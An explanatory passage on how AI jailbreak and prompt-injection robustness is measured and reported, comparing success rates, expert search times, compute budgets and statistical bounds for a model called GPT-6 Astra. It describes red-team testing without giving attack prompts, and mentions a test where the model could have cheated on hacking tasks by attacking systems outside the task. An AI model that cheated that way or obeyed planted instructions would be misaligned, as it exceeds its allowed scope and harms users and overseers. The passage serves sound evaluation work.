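Even a small failure rate per attempt can make a successful attack likely over many attempts. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted planted instructions 99.79% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 88%, though clustering of failures would again lower that figure. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% on Astra within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. As with the eight replies per request from PaLM-2, the average success rate for a single attempt is uncertain,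 and on Astra it could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

Finally, people disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after the model's launch in June 2026, and Anthropic said it was not a real one. Judges can differ a lot even without an attack. OpenAI scored 99.8% of Astra's replies to severe biological requests as safe, while the outside tester SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both figures can be right, because the two groups used different requests and a reply can be safe without being a refusal.

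### How official claims are worded

Public summaries tend to omit most of these details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", without a number. Another OpenAI announcement gives refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The system card adds a confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and says the model was tested without the classifiers that protect it in production.

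The UK AI Security Institute words its results as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described is a claim of this kind. The table sets out what the 7-hour figure covers, beside OpenAI's 91.5%:

| | UK AI Security Institute: over 7 hours | OpenAI: 91.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answering requests about biological misuse | Giving unsafe help with cyberattacks |
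| Inputs | One attack that works across a range of requests | A fixed set of prompts by attacker models |
| Access | An expert posing as an attacker, in a test arranged with the developer | Prompts sent to the model without its production safeguards |
| Search budget | The expert's time, which is the result | Spent beforehand on writing the prompts |
| Tries | As many as the time allowed | One verdict per prompt |
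| Judge | High compliance, with accuracy close to that of a model without safeguards | Whether the model refused |

Only the first claim fits the effort standard, because a refusal rate on ready-made prompts doesn't indicate how long a new search would take. The ratio of about 40 between the 7-hour and 10-minute tests reflects both the strength of the defences and what attackers had already published, because the expert in the 10-minute test applied a public vulnerability, while the 7-hour test required a new attack. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

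On 9 September 2026, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI applies this to a test in which Astra could have cheated on very hard hacking tasks by attacking nearby systems outside the task, but never did. Because OpenAI deliberately picked the hardest tasks, even a very large number of runs without cheating would not give a 3/n bound on Astra's rate of cheating in ordinary use.

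The card also reports how much computation went into searching for jailbreaks. One measured part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents), counting only the computation of the model under test. The searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The searches found some jailbreaks, for which OpenAI added mitigations, while four outside organizations found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The 200,000 hours measure the effort spent searching, but to show how much computation it takes to find a jailbreak, OpenAI would have to report how much the searches had used before each discovery.

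The reasoning behind the 3/n bound also applies to searches. Suppose the four outside organizations ran independent searches, each with probability s of succeeding. The probability that all four fail is (1 − s)⁴, which equals 0.05 when s is about 0.53. (The shortcut 3/n is too rough for such a small n.) Four failed searches are thus compatible with a slightly better than even chance that a fifth, comparable team would succeed. Bringing the upper bound on s below 5% would take 59 independent failures, and the result would still apply only to searches with similar access, skill and budget.
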